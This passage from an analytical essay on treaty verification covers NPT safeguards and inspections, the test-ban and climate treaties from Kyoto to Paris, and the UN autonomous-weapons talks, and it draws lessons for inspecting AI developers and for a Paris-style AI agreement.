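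An internal American history, declassified by the U.S. Department of State (2018), records the objections. Japanese industry feared that inspectors would steal its secrets. Japan's ambassador argued that the treaty need only say that safeguards were meant to check the flow of nuclear material, without mentioning facilities. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, worried that France, which would not sign, would escape controls and draw investment away from its neighbours. He added that Italy's constitution prohibited treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. The German cabinet feared that the rules would jeopardise Euratom and jointly owned plants.

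These objections combined corporate resistance with concerns about sovereignty, and some also reflected rivalry. A Japanese company might tolerate an inspector if its American competitor had to admit one too. But Bunn thought the German and Italian doubts were partly about whether to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday, and protecting trade secrets could not resolve those doubts.

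The compromise came from a suggestion by the deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to treat Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like its outside auditors, who would test the bookkeepers' work without repeating all of it. Bunn and a Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, had got to know each other on walks in the mountains near Geneva, and they discussed how the two inspectorates could cooperate. Timerbaev proposed that states could make safeguards agreements "either individually or together with other States", which let Euratom negotiate as a group without being named in the text. Neither delegation had permission to change its position, so each told its own government that the resulting draft came from the other side.

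It still took months to satisfy the allies. In November 1967 West Germany proposed a version of "verification" that one American official read as an attempt to keep IAEA inspectors out of the Euratom area altogether. Philip Farley, a State Department official, then suggested replacing the inspection article with a statement that safeguards were desirable. He argued that inspectors would see only declared sites and so would add little protection against a state that built a secret plant. The arms control agency replied that countries needed reassurance about their neighbours, and gave the example of Egypt's suspicions of Israel. The agency won the argument, although events in Iraq later exposed the weakness Farley had identified.

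### Sharing the risk of espionage

On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American plants to IAEA inspection once the treaty's safeguards took effect. The offer covered government and private activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", according to N.Z. Press Association's *Nuclear Treaty Appeals*, which quoted Johnson. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The American offer was meant to expose American companies to the same risk of espionage as German and Japanese ones. West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, called it a significant step towards equality. Canada had already said it would drop its complaint about discrimination if the Americans and British publicly accepted safeguards.

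The offer placed few constraints on the United States, which decided for itself which plants to exclude. The IAEA also had no strong reason to spend money inspecting a country that was allowed to have nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt compared the American position to that of a traveller who may choose which suitcases customs officers examine. The Soviet Union refused to make a similar offer. Japan welcomed Johnson's promise but still wanted a general review of the IAEA's rules.

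The final text required each state to accept safeguards it would negotiate in an agreement with the IAEA, which left much of the dispute for later. Euratom's non-nuclear members signed the treaty but delayed ratification until they had seen acceptable rules. Because the treaty would have meant little without West Germany, their threat to stay out gave them considerable influence over the drafting.

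The result was a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which appeared as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). Earlier rules, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), had already told the agency to protect industrial secrets. The new model went much further:

- Inspectors may check only whether nuclear material has gone into explosives. They must concentrate on "strategic points" in the flow of material and avoid hampering the plant.
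- The agency may ask for only the minimum information it needs. A state can require it to study sensitive designs on the state's own premises, without taking copies away.
- A state can object to individual inspectors, and the agency must then propose others. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's board can take up the matter.
- Each state keeps its own accounts, which the agency verifies with independent measurements.

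The last provision put the bookkeeping role into practice and applied it to every country. The IAEA describes the model as a shift from rules for particular facilities to a system covering the whole fuel cycle. This broader coverage gave the agency more authority, even as states narrowed what its inspectors could see at each site.

Accounting also has limits. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships out 790. It should have 110 left, but a count finds 104. If the measurements could be off by 1 percent of the amount received, or 8 kilograms, inspectors cannot tell whether the missing 6 were stolen or are a measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors at a large plant therefore also need cameras and seals to help detect thefts too small for the measurements to reveal.

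According to Goldschmidt, West Germany, Italy and Japan ratified the treaty in 1975 and 1976, after long parliamentary debates about commercial competition. By then France had promised to follow the treaty's rules on exports, which removed one of the last obstacles.

### India's objection

India never joined the treaty. Its delegate V. C. Trivedi argued in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) that the draft prohibited weapons for unarmed countries while allowing armed ones to build more. He saw no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". He proposed that every state stop making nuclear weapons and that inspection apply equally to all. He also complained that the draft did not stop nuclear powers from helping one another and had no controls to prevent them from passing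 weapons to other countries. This mattered especially to India, he said, because China opposed any such treaty and might share its weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State history, Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, told the American ambassador in 1968 that the treaty would also leave China free to develop its own nuclear capacity.

Trivedi was right about the treaty's inequality, and countries with no plans to build a bomb made the same complaint. Romania wanted controls on every state, and West Germany repeatedly called the safeguards discriminatory. American negotiators did not really dispute the point. They replied that the Soviet Union would never accept inspectors, so insisting on equal treatment would mean no treaty.

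Equal treatment would probably not have satisfied India. Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, examined Indian government papers from April 1968 and concluded that officials had decided to reject the treaty before the final talks at the UN. One diplomat, M. A. Husain, advised against proposing amendments, because this might imply that India would sign if it got them. He privately thought it hard to justify including disarmament measures in the treaty, but recommended that India keep arguing for them. A committee of senior officials told India's delegates to vote for stronger disarmament provisions and then say they did not go far enough. The delegates were also told not to suggest that China was the main reason for refusing.

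India's refusal to join the treaty owed much to rivalry with China and a wish to keep its options open, if we judge a refusal by what change would end it. Domestic politics mattered too. The American embassy attributed the cabinet committee's decision in April entirely to domestic politics, and Kumar describes public pressure for a bomb after China's tests. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, calling it peaceful. It still rejects calls to join, and *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), from its Permanent Mission to the UN, bases this on the principle that treaties bind only states that freely consent.

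### Iraq, North Korea and the limits of safeguards

Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted IAEA inspectors throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors already visited. Iraq had used several methods, including one that the Americans had used at Oak Ridge and that General Groves had said in 1946 would be easy to hide in a factory. The 1972 model agreement allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency had relied on routine visits to declared material.

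In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A state that adopts it must declare much more of its nuclear activity, including uranium mines, relevant research and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice or less, and take samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. The protocol still protects commercial secrets through "managed access", which lets a state, for example, cover sensitive equipment if inspectors can answer their question another way. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but adoption is voluntary, so a country with something to hide can decline.

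North Korea posed a different problem, because inspectors detected that something was wrong. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full safeguards until 1992. Samples then suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in 1993, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, claiming that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a bomb in 2006. It had acquired civil technology and expertise as a member, then withdrew and openly built weapons. Detection did not deter North Korea as it deterred cheating in the worked game, because governments had years of warning but could not agree on a response that would stop it.

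These failures are serious, but few countries have followed North Korea. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them now. American security guarantees, pressure from both superpowers and the cost of a bomb partly explain why so few states built one, and the treaty's contribution is hard to isolate. Safeguards probably helped by giving countries such as West Germany and its neighbours a way to show each other that they were not building nuclear weapons.

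### The test-ban vote

The Senate approved the NPT by a large majority in March 1969, after Richard Nixon had helped to delay the vote until Lyndon Johnson left office. The treaty required the United States to give up almost nothing. The Senate later rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which restricted America's own weapons. President Bill Clinton signed it in 1996, but Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, held it up for two years. When Democrats demanded action, the Republican leadership abruptly scheduled a vote for October 1999. Supporters soon realised that they would lose, and 62 senators asked for a postponement, but a smaller group insisted on going ahead. The treaty received 48 votes in favour, short of the 67 it needed, and 51 against.

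Opponents argued that monitors might miss very small explosions and that the United States might one day need tests to keep its weapons reliable. Both were real technical disputes, but the timing of the vote left little chance to resolve them. The vote was a domestic veto of the kind Putnam described. The United States has nevertheless conducted no nuclear explosions since 1992. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify.

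The test-ban treaty was especially vulnerable because it required ratification by 44 listed countries. American negotiators had avoided this mistake with the NPT in 1968. Italy wanted the NPT to wait for 80 ratifications, including those of the ten countries with the most nuclear power. The United States insisted on ratification by the three nuclear powers that had sponsored the treaty and any 40 other countries, because naming the others would have let governments that disliked the treaty block it.

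### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The NPT remains in force, but its parties increasingly disagree about whether the nuclear powers have met their obligations. The parties review the treaty every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They have often failed, and the conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third failure in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Russia had blocked the document in 2022 over references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, and the United States had blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference.

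Disarmament would have been contentious even without the dispute over Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of it. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the failed text was modest and reaffirmed promises from earlier conferences. The treaty still binds its members after a failed review, but attacks on inspected sites may make governments more afraid to tell inspectors where their facilities are, as Soviet officials were in 1946.

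New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

### Inspecting AI developers

AI companies and their governments would have good reason to repeat the industrial-espionage objection. The NPT experience suggests they might accept inspection if rules narrowed its purpose and kept sensitive material on site. For instance, inspectors could examine a developer's records on the developer's own computers and leave with only an agreed finding. A government could also refuse a particular inspector while still accepting inspection. West Germany and Japan settled for protections of this kind even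 though they never got fully equal treatment.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier task, though, because they can often weigh material without learning how a plant works. AI inspectors might need to examine the secrets themselves, which are the model's weights and training methods. A thief with enough computers could use copied weights almost at once, whereas stolen nuclear designs take longer to exploit. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from his employer, a Dutch contractor for the European enrichment project, and Pakistan then needed years to build a working plant. Refusing inspectors does not protect secrets from insiders like Khan.

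The bookkeeper-and-auditor arrangement could also work for AI. A national agency would inspect its own country's developers, and an international body would check the agency's work. This would keep most secrets within the country, but a rival could call it self-inspection, as the Soviet Union did with Euratom. This problem would be greatest between the United States and China. The NPT required inspections in countries without the bomb but exempted those that had it, so it is better evidence that middle powers will accept AI inspectors than that the leading AI states will.

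Speed would be another problem for an AI treaty. Japan did not ratify the NPT until eight years after it opened for signature, and the Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Frontier models change much faster, so states would need to be able to update the inspection rules without renegotiating the treaty's basic promises. The NPT partly allowed for this by leaving the details of inspection to separate agreements with the IAEA, but each country could still refuse the Additional Protocol's stronger inspections.

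## Climate treaties from Kyoto to Paris

Climate negotiators separated basic promises from detailed rules more fully than the drafters of the NPT had. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, committed governments to the general aim of preventing dangerous warming and left specific limits on greenhouse gases to later agreements. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries, and the United States refused to join. The Paris Agreement of 2015 took nearly the opposite approach by letting every country choose its own target, and almost every country joined.

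### Rich and poor countries

The 1992 convention put the wealthy democracies, the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe on a list called Annex I. The other 129 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, counted as developing. Under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", rich countries would act first, because they had caused most of the problem and could better afford to fix it.

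At first even the rich countries had no binding limits, because the United States would not accept any. The Senate approved the convention by voice vote in October 1992. In 1995 the parties adopted the Berlin Mandate, in which they agreed to negotiate numerical limits for the Annex I countries and exempted developing countries from new commitments.

The exemption was reasonable for countries whose people used far less energy than Americans did. But an exempt country moved to the group with emission limits only if it agreed to, and few had reason to. South Korea joined the OECD, the organisation of rich economies, in 1996 and still counted as developing. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006 and still had no emission limit.

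### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed signing any agreement that limited the emissions of Annex I countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. *Senate Report 105-54*, the committee's explanation of the resolution, extended both conditions to any agreement reached after Kyoto.

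The resolution had no legal force, but 65 senators had sponsored it and a treaty needed 67 Senate votes. In Putnam's terms, the Senate had announced a narrow American win-set before the talks began. This could not get American negotiators better terms, because the Berlin Mandate had already ruled out what the Senate demanded and developing countries did not intend to give up their exemption.

Byrd took climate change seriously, but in a statement printed in the Congressional Record he worried that the protocol would hurt American industry while "failing to address a looming threat to the global environment". Another senator complained in the Record that the treaty left out the countries that would soon emit the most. These objections concern rivalry, since American factories would bear costs that Chinese and Mexican ones escaped, and a treaty with limits for everyone might have answered them.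 But the condition about economic harm let senators reject even such a treaty, so American negotiators could not win the Senate's approval just by bringing China in.

### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol required developed countries as a group to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average, from 2008 to 2012. Each had its own target, such as 8 percent for the European Union and 7 percent for the United States, and could meet part of it by buying credits from others. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. At a conference in Buenos Aires that month, the administration tried and failed to bring developing countries into an emissions trading system, which might have met the Senate's demand, in the Byrd–Hagel resolution, that those countries also limit their emissions. In March 2001 President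 George W. Bush rejected the protocol for both of the reasons in the resolution, that it exempted developing countries and that it would seriously harm the US economy.

The refusal nearly stopped the treaty from taking effect. Kyoto needed ratification by 55 parties, including Annex I countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36 percent of those emissions, so Russia, with 17 percent, could decide the outcome. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

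Under Kyoto, a country that exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes would lose 13 million tonnes from its allowance in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by refusing a target for that period. Canada was far above its target and withdrew in 2011. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused new targets. The countries that remained bound by their targets to the end of 2012 all met them, some with the help of credits. Eastern European countries met theirs easily because much of their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. Meanwhile, China's emissions grew by much more than the Kyoto countries cut.

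### What the Global Climate Coalition did

American companies had started organising against binding limits well before Kyoto. In *Advocating inaction*, the sociologist Robert Brulle (2022) reconstructed the history of the Global Climate Coalition from tax filings, congressional testimony, archives, press reports and interviews. The National Association of Manufacturers set up the coalition in June 1989 with 16 member organisations. The ozone treaty had recently imposed mandatory limits on the chemical industry, and the founders wanted to prevent similar limits on carbon. Membership reached 79 in 1991. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45 percent of members on average, and oil and gas organisations about 15 percent.

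The coalition was fairly cheap to run. In 1994 companies paid dues of $2,500 to $10,000, and the coalition's recorded spending over its whole life was $8.3 million. It sent 25 people to the Berlin conference in 1995, where it lost. Its public relations firm then planned a campaign in the districts of important members of Congress to argue that the science was uncertain, that limits would be costly, and that the United States would lose sovereignty. Companies that wanted to avoid the cost of limits thus promoted the sovereignty objection, which makes it hard to tell how many politicians held it independently.

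The coalition's own scientists undermined the first message in December 1995, when they told it in an internal memorandum that nearly all the contrarian scientists' arguments were false. That month the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate. The coalition nonetheless joined others in accusing Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind that finding, of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chairman publicly defended Santer, and governments endorsed the report in 1996.

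The coalition had more success with economic arguments. It commissioned studies of what limits would cost, and one of their main authors later said that they had intentionally ignored the cost of doing nothing. It helped Byrd and Hagel find support for their resolution, and its chief executive recalled weekly meetings with members of Congress. In September 1997 it formed a separate group with several trade associations, which spent $13 million on advertisements with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". The campaign used the developing countries' exemption as an argument against any treaty. At the 1992 Rio conference, the coalition had demanded that poor countries cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle interprets this as a condition chosen because poor countries would never meet it.

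The coalition's influence is less certain. In 2001 the talking points for a White House meeting with its representatives included the line "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". This may have been flattery, but Bush's stated reasons matched the coalition's arguments. Brulle acknowledges that other industry groups, large companies and think tanks were also active. Many of the senators in the 95 to 0 vote later supported limits on emissions, so the vote probably reflected a widespread objection to the exemption, one that the coalition encouraged but did not create. After Kyoto the coalition struggled to raise money for another campaign because its members thought the Senate would block the treaty anyway.

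### How companies split

BP left the coalition in October 1996, and most of the large oil and car companies followed over the next few years, under pressure from shareholders and campaigners. A coalition official said many firms also left because they thought the treaty was dead and turned their attention elsewhere. The coalition became a group of trade associations in 2000 and announced its end in January 2002, ten months after Bush rejected Kyoto.

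The fight then moved to Congress. In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) searched almost two million lobbying records for terms such as "cap and trade" and estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion on climate lobbying between 2000 and 2016. Spending stayed below $50 million a year until 2006 and peaked at $362 million in 2009. Democrats controlled the White House and both houses of Congress that year, and a bill to cap emissions passed the House of Representatives but never passed the Senate. Utilities spent $554 million over the whole period, fossil-fuel companies $370 million and transport companies $252 million. Business associations and the industries that produce or use fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1.

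That ratio overstates how united business was, because the data record what each organisation spent but not which side it took. Utilities that burned mostly natural gas supported the 2009 bill, since a price on carbon would hurt their coal-burning competitors more. Companies with very high or very low emissions lobbied the most, and those in between had less at stake. Brulle concludes that competition within and between industries largely determined the content of climate bills. Some companies belonged both to a coalition that supported a cap and to another that opposed it. They may have preferred no law but wanted to influence any that passed. When the chance of a law disappeared, the companies in the supportive coalition stopped lobbying for one.

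### Checking China's emissions at Copenhagen

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first period. *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, by Lieberman for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the 1997 conditions still applied. President Barack Obama offered to cut American emissions by about 17 percent from 2005 levels by 2020. China promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent over the same years.

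China's promise to emit less carbon per unit of output allowed its total emissions to keep rising. If its economy grew by 8 percent a year for 15 years, it would be 3.17 times as large. Even with 45 percent less carbon per unit of output, emissions would be about 1.74 times their starting level (3.17 × 0.55). Other governments could judge whether China had kept this promise only if they trusted both its emissions figures and its economic statistics.

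The United States therefore wanted outside checks. China was willing to publish reports on its own policies but would accept international verification only for foreign-funded projects. Obama told the conference that without accountability any agreement would be "empty words on a page", and his secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, made transparency a condition of American support for a fund of $100 billion a year for poor countries. On the last evening Obama joined a meeting between China's premier, Wen Jiabao, and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. They agreed on "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that would "ensure that national sovereignty is respected". Other governments could ask about China's figures, but nobody could inspect the sources or declare China in breach.

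China had offered a numerical target but refused to have it verified, which points to sovereignty as the obstacle. It also resisted targets that did not name it. Britain's climate secretary, Ed Miliband, complained afterwards that China had vetoed a goal of halving global emissions by 2050, along with an 80 percent cut for developed countries. China might have objected because the two goals together implied a limit on developing countries' emissions. Suppose developed and developing countries each emit 50 units. Halving the total leaves 50, and an 80 percent cut leaves developed countries with 10, so developing countries would have to come down to 40.

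The conference could adopt an agreement only by consensus. A handful of countries, including Venezuela, Bolivia and Sudan, objected to the Copenhagen Accord, which a few leaders had made in private, so the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it. In the following months, however, governments responsible for most of the world's emissions sent in pledges that they had written themselves.

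### The design of the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement turned this improvised system into a treaty. Each party must prepare a target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submit a new one every five years. It must also adopt domestic measures aimed at meeting the target, but missing the target does not in itself break the treaty. No one else has to approve the target, although each new one is supposed to go further than the last.

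Under the Paris Agreement, every party must regularly report its emissions and progress, with some flexibility for poor countries. Experts examine these reports, and other governments may ask questions about them. The treaty requires the process to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. This extended to every party the protection China had won at Copenhagen. A compliance committee can help a country that falls behind but cannot penalise it. Every five years the parties assess their collective progress, without ranking individual countries.

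On Abbott and Snidal's scale, Paris imposes a firm obligation to report but gives outsiders little authority to act on those reports. *Unilateral or reciprocal climate policy?*, a study of Chinese opinion, contrasts Kyoto's reliance on reciprocity with a Paris system of "internationally coordinated and monitored unilateralism". Governments no longer had to agree on who should cut how much, the question that had divided them since 1992. China now had a target, which it had set itself, as had every other party. By the mid-2020s every UN member except Iran, Libya and Yemen had joined the agreement.

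Governments may have less freedom to choose their climate targets than many of them assumed. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that targets must reflect a country's highest possible ambition and that governments must make serious efforts to meet them. The opinion is not binding, but domestic courts can use it to interpret binding duties.

### One word and the US Senate

The Americans had a further reason to want self-chosen targets. Obama had no prospect of winning the 67 Senate votes needed to approve a treaty, but a president can join some international agreements on his own authority. His lawyers thought Paris could be one of them if its binding duties were mostly procedural. The Senate had already approved the 1992 convention, which required reports, and existing American law allowed the government to regulate emissions. A legally binding emissions target would have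 been a new obligation of the kind that senators had insisted in 1997 on approving themselves.

On 12 December 2015, the final day of the Paris conference, American lawyers noticed that Article 4 of the final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emissions cuts. Earlier drafts had said "should", and in a treaty "shall" creates a duty. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, told Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister chairing the conference, that the United States could not accept the change. An official later read out a list of minor corrections that included restoring "should", and Fabius quickly declared the agreement adopted. Openly renegotiating the wording might have encouraged other countries to demand changes too.

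Obama formally joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016, on the same day as China, without asking the Senate to approve it. Many Republicans thought he should have asked. The agreement partly met the first Byrd–Hagel condition, because developing countries had to set targets too, but by then many senators opposed almost any climate agreement.

### The United States leaves, returns and leaves again

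Barack Obama had joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, so Donald Trump could also leave it without one. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would withdraw. The agreement did not allow notice until three years after it took effect and required a further year's wait, so the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and this time only the one-year wait applied, so the United States left on 27 January 2026.

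Bypassing the Senate made it easy for the United States to join the Paris Agreement and later rejoin it. This probably did little to make leaving easier, since presidents have also left treaties that the Senate had approved. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention as well. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 vote would still be sufficient.

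### What has happened to emissions

Global emissions have kept rising since Paris, but more slowly. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated them at 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. They grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after that. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

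Projected warming has fallen too. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections for this century were 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. In October 2026, UNEP expected 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments kept their latest pledges in full, Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported. Both figures are well above the Paris goal of staying well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C, and UNEP considers it too late to avoid exceeding 1.5°C, at least temporarily. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimates that the American withdrawal would by itself add about 0.1°C, and attributes some of that year's apparent progress to changes in method.

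Much of the improvement came early. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) found that progress had essentially stalled for five years, and that projected warming under current policies had risen slightly, from 2.6°C to 2.7°C. The agreement is meant to raise ambition mainly through a round of new targets every five years. About two-thirds of countries submitted targets in the latest round, and these would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Staying below 2°C would require a cut of about 24 percent, and the most ambitious path UNEP still considers possible would require 45 percent.

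It is hard to say how much of the slowdown Paris caused. Solar and wind power spread faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, and countries would have built much of it without a treaty. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but governments might have adopted some of those policies anyway.

The same difficulty affects any comparison between strict treaties and broad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict treaty requires a 20 percent cut and attracts countries with 30 percent of emissions, which lowers the world total by 6 percent. A looser treaty attracts countries with 95 percent of emissions, which choose cuts averaging 8 percent and lower the world total by 7.6 percent. The looser treaty appears to do better, but if the strict treaty's members would have cut 10 percent without it and the looser treaty's members 6 percent, the strict treaty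 caused a 3 percent reduction and the looser one only 1.9 percent. Wide membership is worth more if the reports and repeated rounds of targets lead governments to cut more than they had already planned, and the latest round suggests that this effect is weak.

### Free-riding or domestic conflict?

Most theories of climate politics start from free-riding. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts while all countries share the benefit, so each would like the others to do the work. On this view, a treaty must make countries' efforts depend on one another and catch those that cheat. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged this account in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), arguing that the main conflict is within each country, between those who would lose from climate policy, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain. In their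 account, a government acts when the winners are politically stronger.

Aklin and Mildenberger used quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers to look for two patterns they thought free-riding should produce. Countries should respond to what others do, and they should do little without a treaty that restrains free-riders. Instead, they found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did and whether or not such a treaty existed. Europe went ahead with its carbon market after Bush rejected Kyoto, for example, and no country followed the United States out of Paris when it first left. They also argued that much of the evidence usually cited for free-riding can be explained equally well by domestic conflict. A senator who complains about China's exemption may be worried about free-riding, or may be using the complaint to protect a coal mine.

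Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of free-riding predict neither pattern, so their absence does not count against the theory. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm worldwide and one country suffers a tenth of it. Acting only for itself, the country will make any cut that costs less than $10 a tonne, whatever others do, but not the cuts costing between $10 and $100, which would benefit the world as a whole. A free-riding country in this model therefore makes some cuts, but too few, and does not match other countries' efforts. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, maintained that the theory's supporters still lacked evidence for it.

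The reply is correct about the model, but the model makes a testable prediction. A country that suffers a fifth of the harm should accept costs of up to $20 a tonne, so larger countries should set higher carbon prices. Carbon price data from 2020 show no such pattern after adjustment for other differences between countries. This is some evidence against free-riding as the main explanation, though governments also cut emissions through subsidies and regulations that a carbon price does not capture.

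Other studies examine whether countries influence one another at all. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* found that other countries promised between 2.5 and 10.8 times the reductions the United States promised under Paris, and took this as a sign that American policy can prompt pledges elsewhere. The ratio alone cannot show that, because the other countries might have pledged as much without the United States. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten large emitting countries and found that a foreign government's unconditional pledge increased public support for ambitious policy, but an offer to act if others act, the usual tool against free-riding, did not.

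Domestic conflict explains the American record better than free-riding does. The United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, which set no targets for developing countries, but it also left the Paris Agreement twice, even though developing countries had targets under it. Each change of course followed a change of president. Free-riding and rivalry still mattered to senators in 1997, if only because they gave opponents of limits an argument that nearly everyone could accept.

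### A Paris-style agreement on AI

Governments could copy the Paris design for AI fairly easily. Each state would publish its own limits on frontier development, report on how its companies complied, and take questions from other states. A US president might be able to join without Senate approval if existing law allowed the government to collect reports from the companies. China has accepted international questions about its emissions under the Paris design and might accept them about its AI companies.

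The design suits emissions better than AI because every tonne that Germany avoids emitting helps, whatever China does, so even partial success is worth having. If one AI laboratory could cause a catastrophe, restraint by all the others would reduce the danger only to the extent that it made that laboratory less likely to cause one. Outsiders can also estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use and from satellites, while a training run leaves them much less to observe. As in the worked game, even a state that fears catastrophe needs some confidence that its rival will hold back too. Compulsory reports might provide that confidence if outsiders could check them, but China would not yield on outside checks at Copenhagen.

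## Autonomous weapons talks at the United Nations

Since 2014, governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks are the longest-running attempt to write binding rules for military AI. For more than a decade, some of the world's strongest military powers have relied on the same consensus rule that a handful of governments used at Copenhagen to stop a climate conference from adopting an accord. In November 2026 governments agreed to keep working on a text until 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

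### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty meant to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. The convention itself contains only general provisions, and its bans and limits are in five protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, but each protocol binds only the states that separately accept it.

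The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent, because states banned the weapon before armies used it. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that the protocol has 111 parties. They include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. But the parties gave up little, because none of them depended on such lasers.

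CCW parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. Even if each of the 128 governments were 99 percent likely to accept a text, and each decided independently, the chance that none would object would be only about 28 percent. In practice, governments watch one another, and most give way when they are alone in objecting. But a government that dislikes the text more than it dislikes being isolated can still block it.

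### From informal meetings to a draft text

Diplomats held three rounds of informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Any party can take part, and the group also works by consensus. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. All states could accept these principles because they mostly restated existing duties. In 2021 a CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate anything stricter.

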